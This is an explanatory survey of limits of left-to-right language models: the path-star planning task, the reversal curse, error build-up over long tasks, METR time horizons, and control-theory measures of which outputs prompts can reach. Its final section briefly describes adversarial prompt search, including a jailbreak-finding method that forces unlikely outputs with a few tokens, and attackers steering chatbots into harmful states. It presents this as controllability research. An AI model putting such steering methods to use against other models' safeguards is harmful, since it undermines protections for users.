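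In the reversed version, the model writes 23, 44, 6, 17, and each node requires a single lookup. GPT-Mini and Mamba also learned this almost perfectly on all but the graphs with twenty arms. The model is still trained on next-token prediction with teacher forcing and still writes one token at a time, but neither prevents it from solving the task when the answer gives the steps in a workable order.

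For the last column, the experimenters replaced the revealed part of the answer with identical dummy tokens, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. GPT-2 large learned the later nodes first, as expected if it worked backwards from the goal. But models are hard to train this way. Mamba failed on every graph, and GPT-Mini solved only the smallest.

The effect is milder in three-digit addition. Hiding the true answer during training let GPT-Mini learn from fewer examples than ordinary training did, and writing the sum from the last digit to the first worked better still.

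### How much of the failure is due to the objective

Frydenlund (2024) independently reproduced the failure in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*. None of eleven training runs learned the task, even with only two arms. A model that had to predict only the first step also failed, and Bachmann and Nagarajan found the same with GPT-2 large. The first step is therefore hard even without the shortcut, and the shortcut only removes the help that training on the other steps could have given.

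The order of the edges matters too. When Frydenlund kept each arm's edges together and in order, and put the question before the graph, every run with ordinary teacher forcing succeeded on graphs of up to five arms. However, that version allows a shortcut because the first step is always a fixed distance before the goal, so the model can find it by counting positions.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, closed the loophole by mixing the arms while keeping each arm's edges in order. Small transformers still learned the task. With fully shuffled edges, they failed even on nine-node graphs, despite a constant supply of new training graphs. Part of the difficulty comes from the causal mask, which lets information flow only forwards, so a transformer needs one procedure when 6→44 comes before 44→23 in the list and another when it comes after.

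Frydenlund made the task learnable, even with shuffled edges, by hiding or replacing some of the true answer tokens during training, a common way of adding noise. If the model has to predict 44 while 6 is hidden, it can look for the edge that ends at 23, which is also the first step in finding 6. Training therefore includes easier versions of the task, and a partial solution lowers the loss.

Frydenlund argues that these results refute the claim that the standard method cannot learn the task. They do refute it as a general claim, but hiding answer tokens also weakens teacher forcing. The success of hiding them therefore supports Bachmann and Nagarajan's diagnosis that revealing the answer removes useful training signal. Training also succeeded less often as the graphs grew.

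### Changing the loss or the data

Several groups have since used the path-star task to test additions to next-token training. Models trained with any of these methods can still generate text from left to right as usual.

The most widely used addition is multi-token prediction, in which extra output heads predict tokens further ahead. With N heads, the loss at position t is

−Σₙ log P(xₜ₊ₙ | x₁, …, xₜ), with n running from 1 to N

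Predicting several tokens at once with separate heads breaks the strict chain rule, because every head predicts from the same summary of the text so far, without access to the other heads' predictions (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025, in the survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*). If a story might continue with "New York" or "Los Angeles", separate heads can predict "New" and "Angeles". Developers usually add these heads to help training and can drop them afterwards.

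Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026) argue in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* that predicting distant tokens exactly is too hard to be a good training signal. They train the model to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear. A token that next appears d places ahead, within a window of W, gets the score W − d, and all other tokens get minus infinity. A softmax turns the scores into target weights. In the example graph with a window of three, the target weights after 17 are about 0.67 for 6, 0.24 for 44 and 0.09 for 23. The total loss is the usual next-token loss plus the cross-entropy between these target weights and the output of a second head. The model therefore has to represent the whole arm when it chooses which arm to follow.

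On graphs with three or five arms, each three or five nodes long, this method solved every test case. Ordinary training scored 33.8 percent on the smallest graph and 0.1 percent on the largest, where the model apparently had not even learned to follow an arm. Multi-token prediction with four heads solved all the graphs except the largest, where it scored 19.5 percent.

Gerontopoulos, Gidaris and Komodakis (2025), in *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers*, place extra tokens called registers between the ordinary tokens during training. Each register learns to predict a token d places ahead, where d is random. The loss is

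(1 − a) · L_next + a · L_register

where a sets the weight of the extra task. Ordinary tokens cannot attend to the registers, so removing the registers after training changes nothing. For the path-star task, the registers never predicted the very next token, since that would have let them use the Clever Hans cheat. Fine-tuned this way, GPT-2 large solved graphs with arms of five and ten nodes.

In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) change the training data. They copy a later part of the path, place it before the first step and enclose it in special markers. In the example, the model would train on 17, then 44 between markers, then 6, 44, 23. The loss is standard except that it skips the opening marker. The model trains on both original and altered examples, so it can write an answer with or without a subgoal.

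Models trained this way solved graphs with two, five and twenty arms of five nodes each, even without writing a subgoal. On graphs with two arms of ten nodes, accuracy without a subgoal stayed at 50 percent, the same as guessing. It rose to 91 percent when the model wrote its own subgoal first, but only if training had used subgoals of varying length and position. The models also succeeded when the user supplied the subgoal, so the method gives users direct control as well as improving accuracy.

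The newest kind of objective predicts the model's own activations. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, train a small auxiliary network to take the final-layer vector at one position, together with the next token, and predict the final-layer vector at the next position. The loss has three terms:

L = L_next + λ₁ · L_vector + λ₂ · L_KL

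The vector term measures how far the predicted vector is from the real one. The KL term measures how much the token probabilities computed from the two vectors differ. If the auxiliary network could always predict the next vector, the current vector would have to contain everything from earlier tokens that matters for later ones. Teoh and colleagues prove this for the ideal case in which training fully achieves both the next-token and next-vector goals. Attention alone doesn't require the current vector to hold all this information, because a transformer can look up earlier tokens.

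This method solved close to 100 percent of graphs with two arms of ten nodes, five arms of five, and seven arms of seven. It also helped on a less artificial task, in which models learned the street plan of Manhattan from random routes. A standard transformer always predicted a legal next turn on test routes like those in its training data, but its map was still faulty. When the experimenters forced frequent detours on new trips, only 85 percent of its routes stayed valid, compared with 95 percent for both next-latent and multi-token prediction.

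The success rates of these methods are not directly comparable because Zuhri and colleagues used 300,000 graphs and 30 possible labels, while Teoh and colleagues kept the original 200,000 graphs and 100 labels. Teoh and colleagues also found that two earlier methods did worse in this setting than first reported, and note that the earlier experiments used 50 labels and new graphs at every step.

### When the model has memorized the graph

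The outcome changes completely when the model stores the graph in its weights instead of reading it in the prompt. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on a single large path-star graph. Some training examples contained individual edges. In others, the model received the last node of an arm and had to produce the path to it, but these examples covered only some of the arms. The test used the remaining arms, whose edges the model had seen only one at a time.

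The models found paths of six to ten steps in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. On some graphs they reached 100 percent accuracy even when the path examples trained them only on the first step. Mamba could do this too. This should have been practically impossible according to the argument about all-or-nothing search.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues propose that as the model memorizes the edges, it gives nodes on the same arm similar embeddings. It could then choose the first step without chaining lookups, because it would only need to find the neighbour of the start node whose embedding best matches the goal. Measurements of the embeddings showed this clustering, even in models trained on edges alone. When the experimenters froze the embeddings, models failed to learn multi-step lookups. This mechanism does not help when the graph is in the prompt, because the labels are new each time and their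 embeddings carry no information about the arms.

So the argument about exponential search holds only if the model has to build its answer from separate lookups. Training can find a different solution, and according to the paper's title, nobody fully understands why it does so here.

### The reversal curse

Noroozizadeh and colleagues had to train their models on every edge in both directions to get reliable results on large graphs. A model that has learned that 6 leads to 44 does not automatically learn that 44 comes from 6. Berglund and colleagues named this problem in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They fine-tuned language models on invented facts of the form "A is B", such as a fictional composer's name followed by the title of a work. When given the title, the models could not then produce the composer's name.

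Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent correctly 79 percent of the time, but given the parent, it named the child correctly only 33 percent of the time. This test is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts, because people write about the parents of famous actors far more often than about the children of otherwise unknown people. The earlier experiment controls for this difference because the experimenters chose the direction of every sentence.

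Logically, the two directions carry the same information. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | B) = P(A) · P(B | A) / Σ P(A′) · P(B | A′)

where the sum runs over every possible A′. But a language model does not perform this calculation when it reads B. It computes the probability of the next token directly, and training on "A is B" adjusts only the probability of B after A. To use Bayes' rule, the model would have to consider every person it knows and check which of them has this parent.

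*The Factorization Curse* (2024) therefore traces the problem to which tokens a model learns to predict from which others. It proposes training the model to predict tokens in many different orders, similar to masked diffusion models, so that it also learns to use B to predict A. Models trained this way also solved the path-star task reliably, which suggests that both failures come from learning to predict in only one direction.

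A simpler fix is to include the reversed facts in the training data, as Noroozizadeh and colleagues did with their edges. Someone who only uses a model can put the fact in the prompt, since Berglund and colleagues found that models can reverse a statement they have just read. On the path-star task, by contrast, models fail when the graph is in the prompt but succeed when they have memorized it.

### From toy tasks to large models

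Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they consider it unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. Their main example outside graphs and arithmetic is a conjecture about fiction. Suppose Bob betrays his friend Alex and later turns out to have been a double agent. The story's writer must have planned the explanation before writing the betrayal. A model trained with teacher forcing is given the betrayal first and can learn to predict the explanation from it, without learning to plan either. Bachmann and Nagarajan expect such a model to write arbitrary twists and then contrive explanations for them, but they did not test this. Frydenlund considers the conjecture unfounded, or at least extremely limited, because small changes to the task make it learnable.

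Objectives that remove this kind of shortcut have so far brought mostly small gains, though they should make language models much better if the shortcut does serious damage on ordinary text. Zuhri and colleagues found that training 7-billion-parameter models to rank upcoming tokens raised their score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 24.3 to 30.9 percent. The score on the broader MMLU test rose only from 39.5 to 39.7 percent, and the score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 21.7 to 20.4 percent. For 1.3-billion-parameter models, Teoh and colleagues report an average of 59.2 percent with next-latent prediction and 58.8 percent without it. Gerontopoulos and colleagues raised Gemma 2B's score on school mathematics problems from 38.9 to 42.1 percent. Averages like these could hide a severe failure on the few tasks that need planning, but they suggest that most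 text does not resemble a path-star graph.

Current models also rarely have to choose the first step immediately. A reasoning model can write that 23 comes from 44 and 44 from 6 before it answers. This is the reversed task, which GPT-Mini learned on graphs with up to ten arms. Reinforcement learning can make such reasoning more frequent by rewarding the correct answers that follow from it, but only if the model sometimes writes it. If the model always answers immediately, a correct guess gets the same reward as a correct search, so the reward provides no more information about the method than the loss on the first step did.

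Frydenlund describes a 2025 study in which Saparov and colleagues trained transformers to search more varied graphs. The models learned to search small graphs but struggled as the graphs grew, and having them write out a systematic search step by step did not solve the problem.

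## Measurements of accuracy over long tasks

LeCun's formula assumes that a model is equally likely to go wrong at every step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on a task that repeats one easy step many times and requires no planning or outside knowledge.

### The running-sum experiment

The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. The model keeps a running total that starts at zero. In each turn it receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to the total and reports the result. If the first two words are "apple" (12) and "chair" (−40), the correct answers are 12 and −28.

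Sinha and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. Turn accuracy counts an update as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a single mistake in turn 3 doesn't count as a failure in every later turn. Task accuracy requires every update so far to be correct.

The tests used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer immediately, without reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but the task accuracy of the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 95.5 percent per turn would have a task accuracy of about 50 percent after 15 turns. Qwen3-32B started well above 95.5 percent, but its accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

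Larger models stayed accurate for more steps, even when smaller models could do a single step reliably. A benchmark of short questions would miss most of this difference.

### Length and the model's own mistakes

Turn accuracy could fall because the text gets longer or because it contains more of the model's own errors. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers are correct, only length can lower accuracy, so any further drop as the share of errors rises must come from the errors.

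When the record was correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed nearly perfect. Errors in the record lowered the accuracy of every model that answered without reasoning, and larger size did not help. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from the ability to pick up patterns from examples in a prompt, since another wrong sum is a likely continuation of a series of wrong sums.

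The two effects matter to LeCun's argument in different ways. The error rate rises with length even when the model has made no errors so far, so a flawless run is less likely than accuracy on the first few turns would suggest. Self-conditioning begins only after the first error, so it affects only the chance of recovery.

Something similar may happen in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of language-model agents and judged that about 48 percent of those in a simulated household, 33 percent in an online shop and 20 percent on general research questions resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that whether a step in such tasks was correct is often a matter of opinion.

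How fast accuracy falls also depends on how difficult each step is. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of the same sizes on a simpler task, adding one to a counter. The counter stayed correct where the running sum had failed. In both tasks, the model writes a long series of dependent answers from left to right, so the order of writing cannot explain the difference. The running sum requires a lookup and a two-digit addition in every turn, which leaves more room for error.

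### Reasoning before the answer

Qwen3 models that reason before each answer did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern. Or it may help that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn fresh. There is some evidence that the contents of the context matter, because models without reasoning also lasted longer when the experimenters showed them only the most recent turns. Removing older turns works in this task because the next answer depends only on the latest total, but it would not work for an agent that still needs an instruction from an early turn.

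Prompting models to recheck their total before each update worked less well. Gemma3 models improved at first but used up their context window sooner. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check.

Another test gave the model many words at once and asked only for the final sum. The score was the largest number of words at which the model was right at least 80 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3, answering immediately, failed at four words. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, scored over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 120, Grok 4 scored 384, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 432 and GPT-5 scored 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were evenly spread, its score would correspond to about one error in 9,750 steps. These results are from 2025, and developers have since released several newer generations of models.

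A transformer could in principle add a list of numbers in parallel, so a future model might do well on this test without working through the steps. Sinha and colleagues therefore also tested chains of matrix multiplications, which computer scientists believe cannot be parallelized as much. No model could multiply even two matrices without reasoning, but with reasoning, models could again handle much longer chains.

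A newer experiment, in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), is less forgiving because a single wrong bit ruins the result. Models compute MD5, a standard function that turns any file into a short fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depend on the one before. To make the arithmetic reliable, the model repeats each basic operation and the method takes a vote among the answers. The paper presents its result as evidence against a fixed limit at pⁿ. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the weak point was keeping track of the current round, which models failed to do when they did not write its number down.

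### Recovery and outside checks

Task accuracy on the running sum does not measure whether a model notices and repairs its mistakes. *ReflectPO* (2026) measured how often a small model, Qwen3-8B, notices and repairs them in ordinary agent work, using a stronger model to judge each step. Qwen3-8B made at least one error in 96 percent of its runs on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, and in 79 percent on a test of tool use over several turns. Its recovery without help was limited.

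Stronger models do not necessarily correct a larger share of their own mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5 answered 66 percent of questions correctly and repaired 26.8 percent of its errors, while the strongest model answered 94 percent correctly but repaired only 16.7 percent. This may be because the few errors a strong model makes are the hard ones. The survey also concludes that self-correction without an outside signal is unreliable and can lower accuracy.

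Software around the model can make recovery from mistakes easier. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's text and the state of its working environment together at regular points. After a mistake, the agent can return to an earlier point and try again with information about what went wrong. This raised success rates for several models. Returning to an earlier point removes the faulty text that could lead to further errors. It also undoes the damage, but only in an environment that the software controls, so it cannot recall a sent email.

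Breaking a task into smaller pieces also limits the spread of errors, but a model that sees only one piece may not notice a mistake in an earlier one. *LEAD* (2026) therefore has the model look a few steps ahead and compare overlapping predictions before it commits to a step.

A proof assistant such as Lean provides a much stronger check. The model writes a proof in a formal language, and Lean tests each inference against fixed logical rules. If line 4,000 does not follow, Lean rejects it and reports where the problem is, so the model can rewrite that line and keep the rest. A proof that passes contains no invalid inference, regardless of its length or how many attempts failed before it. The model's error rate therefore affects how much computing the proof takes, but not whether the finished proof is sound. Lean cannot supply a step that the model is unable to find, and it cannot check whether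 the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

### Time horizons

Most work has no such checker and no countable steps. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs for it. Its suite contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, and each model typically attempts each task eight times. METR then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

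P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β determines how steeply its success rate falls around that point. The model's own working time does not count toward task length.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts GPT-4's time horizon at about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, reached about twelve hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the Opus figure, which is wide because the model had nearly saturated the test suite. METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January and doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, but only to 31.

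The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

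*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports new measurements from METR. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When asked to design new tests of AI systems, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

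### Which curve fits

If LeCun's formula applied to METR's tasks, each extra minute of human time would multiply the chance of success by the same factor. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord withdrew a proposal of this kind that he had made in 2025. He had proposed that agents fail at a constant rate, which would make the 50 percent horizon a half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

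Ord changed his mind after another researcher fitted METR's data with a more general formula, the Weibull curve:

P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

This is the constant-rate model when k = 1, but when k is below 1, the risk per minute is lower in longer tasks. Every AI model had a k significantly below 1, usually near 0.6, and human test-takers had about 0.37. Newer models have a larger λ, which lowers the risk throughout, but k has barely changed. The formula gives the following success rates, in percent, with the same 50 percent horizon in each case.

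| Curve | Task a tenth as long as the horizon | Task as long as the horizon | Task four times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate (k = 1) | 93 | 50 | 6 |
| Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | 84 | 50 | 20 |
| Human (k = 0.37) | 74 | 50 | 31 |

Success rates are therefore higher than the half-life model predicts on long tasks and lower on short ones. For a twelve-hour horizon, the half-life model predicts 99 percent reliability on tasks of up to about ten minutes. With k = 0.6, the limit is 37 seconds.

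Neither the Weibull curve nor METR's own is clearly better. In a March analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) hid one family of tasks at a time and compared how well different curves predicted the results. A version of its usual curve with the same β for every model did best, and the Weibull curve did nearly as well. But the two can give very different estimates at high reliability. Ord notes that the 99 percent horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's, and that the data are not enough to choose between them.

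Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian used a flexible curve to relate difficulty to human time, and predicted held-out results better than METR's approach, which assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Their curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

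The constant-rate model fits results in mathematics better. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, analysed 3,840 attempts at 50 problems that combine mathematics and programming. When they grouped problems of similar difficulty, exponential decay explained a median of 92 percent of the variation between groups. They call this moderate support for the model, because grouping hides much of the scatter between individual problems. The strongest language models had horizons of 2.5 to 4.3 hours, measured against the five fastest human solvers.

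The risk of failure can fall over the course of a task even if agents never recover from their mistakes. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and twenty hours on the other half. It then completes 73 percent of one-hour tasks and 59 percent of two-hour tasks. The agent therefore fails 27 percent of tasks in the first hour but only 19 percent of the remaining tasks in the second, although the risk is constant within each kind of task.

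Risk per minute of human time also differs from risk per token. Holmes and Schmitt found that for most models the number of tokens per correct answer grows more slowly than human solving time. For GPT-5.4, a problem that takes people ten times as long requires only about 4.4 times as many tokens. A constant risk per token could therefore appear as a falling risk per human minute.

### What task length reveals about generation order

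The models in METR's series write from left to right, and their horizons still grew from minutes to hours. Writing one token at a time therefore does not impose a low fixed limit on the length of tasks a model can complete. However, newer models are also larger, were trained differently, reason for longer and use better tools, and the series does not separate the effects of these changes. Nor does it establish whether a model that writes in another order would have done better.

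The running-sum experiments come closer because they change fewer things at once. Accuracy changes when researchers alter the record of earlier answers, even though the model and the order of writing stay the same. Letting the model reason first raises the result from a handful of steps to hundreds or thousands, again with left-to-right writing. In these tests, accuracy depends heavily on what is in the model's context and how the model has learned to use it. To measure the effect of order itself, researchers would have to give long tasks to a matched pair of models, like the two that Xue and colleagues trained.

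## Measuring which outputs a prompt can reach

Users choose part of a model's context when they write a prompt. To measure how much control this gives them, several groups have borrowed definitions from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to bring a system into a desired state. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) finds that control theory and language model research have been converging faster since 2023.

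### A dialogue as a control system

Suppose again that a company wants replies of exactly forty words. A conversation starts with some opening text x₀. In each turn the user sends a message u, the model writes a reply x, and a program measures a property y of the reply, here its number of words:

xₜ = φ(x₀, …, xₜ₋₁; u₀, …, uₜ₋₁), and yₜ = h(xₜ)

The function φ is the model together with its decoding rule, and h is the measurement. In control theory terms, the texts x are the system's states and the messages u are its inputs. The definitions treat φ as a black box, so they apply to any model.

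The reachable set of an opening contains every value of y that some permitted series of messages can produce in t turns. The controllable set contains the values that are reachable from every opening. Suppose there are only two openings. One can lead to replies of 20 to 60 words, and the other, in which the user has pasted in a long contract, can lead to replies of 50 to 90 words. The controllable set is then 50 to 60 words. A 40-word reply is reachable from the first opening but not the second, so the company cannot count on getting one.

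### Two approaches from 2023

In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) asked whether a user could steer a chatbot into any "state of mind". Users had earlier provoked a popular chatbot into disturbing statements. With enough randomness in the sampling, a model can eventually produce any sentence, so Soatto and colleagues call a model controllable only if the user can reach the target almost with certainty. They also restrict the targets to meaningful sentences, which they define as combinations of text segments found on the internet. A meaning is a group of sentences that a trained classifier treats as equivalent, so the user reaches it by getting the model to produce any one of them.

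Soatto and colleagues conclude that a well-trained chatbot is controllable within this space of meanings, but the conclusion depends on a strong assumption. In the simplest version of their sufficient condition, the user and the chatbot take turns adding one token. With the rest of the conversation fixed, each possible user token must produce a different reply, and these replies must cover the whole vocabulary. The user can then get any reply by choosing the token that produces it. They assume that something similar holds for meanings. They call this assumption the "most fragile element" of their analysis and consider it too resource-intensive to test.

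If users can steer a chatbot into any state, attackers can too. Soatto and colleagues add that the designer can intervene, for example by inserting instructions before the conversation reaches a harmful state. They also argue that a chatbot trained on some toxic text is better at avoiding such text, because it recognises toxic states more reliably.

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) object that an analysis restricted to meaningful sentences is hard to apply, because real inputs can be nonsense. They allow any tokens in the prompt and use greedy decoding to remove randomness from the output. They call a model k-ε controllable on a set of examples if, for at least a share 1 − ε of them, some prompt of at most k tokens produces the target output.

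*What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting* tested Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B on excerpts from Wikipedia. For each excerpt, an algorithm searched for up to ten tokens to place in front of it so that a chosen target became the most probable next token after the excerpt. For longer prompts, the search used a method that other researchers had developed to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model produce content it was trained to refuse. The search succeeded for more than 97 percent of the tokens that actually came next, and for at least 85 percent of the 75 tokens that the model considered most likely. When the target could be any token in the vocabulary, the search succeeded for 46 percent of targets on Falcon-7B.

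Among the targets it reached, a target's original probability hardly affected how long the prompt had to be. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after four prompt tokens or fewer. A developer therefore cannot assume that an output is unreachable just because the model normally gives it a tiny probability.

A successful search proves that a token is reachable, but a failed one does not prove the opposite. Bhargava and colleagues therefore also derived a limit from the other side, for a single attention layer. The layer's output at each position is a sum of a part that comes from the given text and a part that comes from the prompt. Some of the first part points away from the desired output, and the prompt has to cancel it. Each prompt token can contribute at most γ, an amount that depends on the layer's weights, the given text and the size of the token vectors. The output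 is therefore unreachable if

length of the part to cancel > k · γ

If that length is 3 and γ is 0.5, no prompt of five tokens can succeed, but a prompt of six or more might. The theorem does not cover a complete transformer, which has many such layers with MLPs between them.

These results also cast doubt on the simple version of Soatto and colleagues' condition, which requires a single user token to be enough to produce any reply. On Falcon-7B, a search with ten tokens failed for more than half of the randomly chosen targets. This does not refute the postulate, because the search may have missed prompts that work and the postulate concerns meanings rather than single tokens. Neither paper establishes how well a user can control a whole reply. Bhargava and colleagues controlled one token and left longer outputs to future work.

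### How GenCtrl works

GenCtrl, the toolkit that Cheng and colleagues developed largely at Apple, measures whole replies. It needs no access to the model's internals and makes no assumptions about how the model works. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a property with a limited range and divide the range into N bins. For a formality score between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, there are ten bins.
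2. Draw an opening at random, then draw m requests at random, such as requests for stories of different formality.
3. Run a dialogue of a fixed number of turns for each request, and measure the last reply.
4. Count every value within the tolerance of a measured one as reachable from this opening.
5. Repeat this for k openings, and keep only the values that are reachable from all of them.

The bins are necessary because texts are discrete. Even if a model can write at any level of formality, it may never produce a text that scores exactly one third.

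The number of requests follows from a short calculation. If a random request lands in a certain bin with probability at least p, then all m requests miss that bin with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of missing any of up to N such bins is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this chance below δ, the experimenter needs at least N requests and

m ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

With ten bins, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is ln(0.005)/ln(0.95), or about 103.3, so 104 requests are enough for one opening. Cheng and colleagues checked this on Gemma3-4B, using 10,000 sampled replies to approximate the ground truth. The bound held, and about 40 requests would have been enough.

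A single unusual opening could empty the controllable set, so Cheng and colleagues settle for values that are reachable from at least a share 1 − α of openings. A bin that fewer openings can reach survives k of them with probability below (1 − α)ᵏ. To keep the error from wrongly retained bins below ε, with a failure probability of at most δ′, they need

k ≥ ln(ε · δ′) / ln(1 − α)

With α = 0.1 and both error terms at 0.05, the number of openings needed is ln(0.0025)/ln(0.9), or about 56.9, which rounds up to 57. With 104 requests per opening, the test takes 5,928 dialogues.

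With these numbers, the guaranteed confidence in the controllable set is only 0.95 × 0.95⁵⁷, or about 5 percent, because all 57 reachable sets have to be right at once. GenCtrl therefore sets the two failure probabilities jointly. For 95 percent confidence overall, about 200 requests for each of 62 openings are enough, or roughly 12,500 dialogues.

The second bound limits how many bins the method wrongly keeps, but not how many it wrongly discards. If 95 percent of openings can reach a value and the rest never produce it, the value belongs in the set for α = 0.1. But the method keeps that value after 57 openings only about 5 percent of the time, because one failure removes it. Only values that every opening can reach are safe from being wrongly discarded, although Cheng and colleagues describe their estimate as free of such omissions. Low coverage may therefore come from a few unusual openings.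 Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a variant that largely avoids the problem by keeping a bin if enough of the sampled openings reach it.

GenCtrl also defines "unreachable" differently from the earlier work. Bhargava and colleagues count an output as reachable if any of an astronomical number of prompts produces it, whereas GenCtrl disregards results that fewer than 5 percent of the sampled requests produce. Its measure suits customers who make ordinary requests, but not attackers, who need only one prompt that works. Lowering this threshold, p, to 0.001 would raise the number of requests per opening from 104 to 5,296, but random requests would still be very unlikely to include a prompt that only a search algorithm can find.

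### Controlling formality

The main tests used three open models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, with greedy decoding. Another model wrote the dialogue openings, which were unrelated to the task. The user then asked for a story with a given percentage of formality, and a classifier scored the reply. If the score missed the target, the model received a standard message with the requested score, the measured score, and whether the text was too formal or too informal. Dialogues lasted up to five turns.

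When the request contained no examples (0-shot), none of the models covered the full range, and all leaned towards formal text. Gemma3-4B covered barely half the range. When the first request included five examples with their formality levels (5-shot), Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the full range, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. Qwen3-4B followed the requests most closely, with a median error of 0.09 on the scale from 0 to 1. Five examples and one turn gave wider coverage than five turns of feedback without examples for Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, but narrower coverage for SmolLM3-3B.

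The examples probably help in part by defining the task. The phrase "26% formal" has no agreed meaning, and a prompt without examples doesn't show how the classifier assigns its scores. Some of the error without examples may therefore come from an unclear request.

Even with feedback, the models often overshot the target instead of settling on it. Qwen3-4B succeeded in one dialogue with a target of 25.65 percent. Its first reply, "wow i'm so tired of this weather", closely followed one of the examples and scored 12.27. Its second, "i'm really fed up with the rain today", scored 25.24. In another dialogue, with a target of 96.31, its replies stayed above 99.6 despite four corrections, and its fifth reply was identical to its second. GenCtrl would still count that target as reached, because the error is within the tolerance of 0.1 (10 percentage points).

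Amo Alonso and Pavone describe autoregressive decoding as open-loop control, meaning it chooses each token without feedback on the finished text. A user who comments on the reply closes the loop, but the formality dialogues show that a model may not respond to the comments accurately enough for this feedback to work.

Cheng and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters without examples in the prompt. Coverage rose with size, but accuracy improved little beyond the middle of that range. The 14B model's measured scores correlated with the requested ones, so it did respond to the requests, but its average error was still about 0.25. A model that ignored the request and always wrote a text with a score of 0.5 would do equally well, and the error would be 0.33 if both requests and scores were random.

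### Length, word length and parity

In other tasks, which do not depend on a formality classifier, the models had to write a string of 1 to 10 characters, a sentence with a given average word length between 2 and 10 letters, or a positive integer that was even or odd. The table gives the share of the range covered after five examples and up to five turns.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
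|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | below 1 | 1 | 1 |
| String length | below 0.8 | below 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average word length | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Even or odd | below 1 | 1 | below 1 |

Success on one task did not predict success on another. Gemma3-4B covered the whole formality range but could not produce both even and odd numbers from every opening. SmolLM3-3B had high average accuracy on even and odd numbers but failed the controllability test because its accuracy depended on the opening. A few bad openings are enough to cause this failure, and average accuracy alone would not have revealed it.

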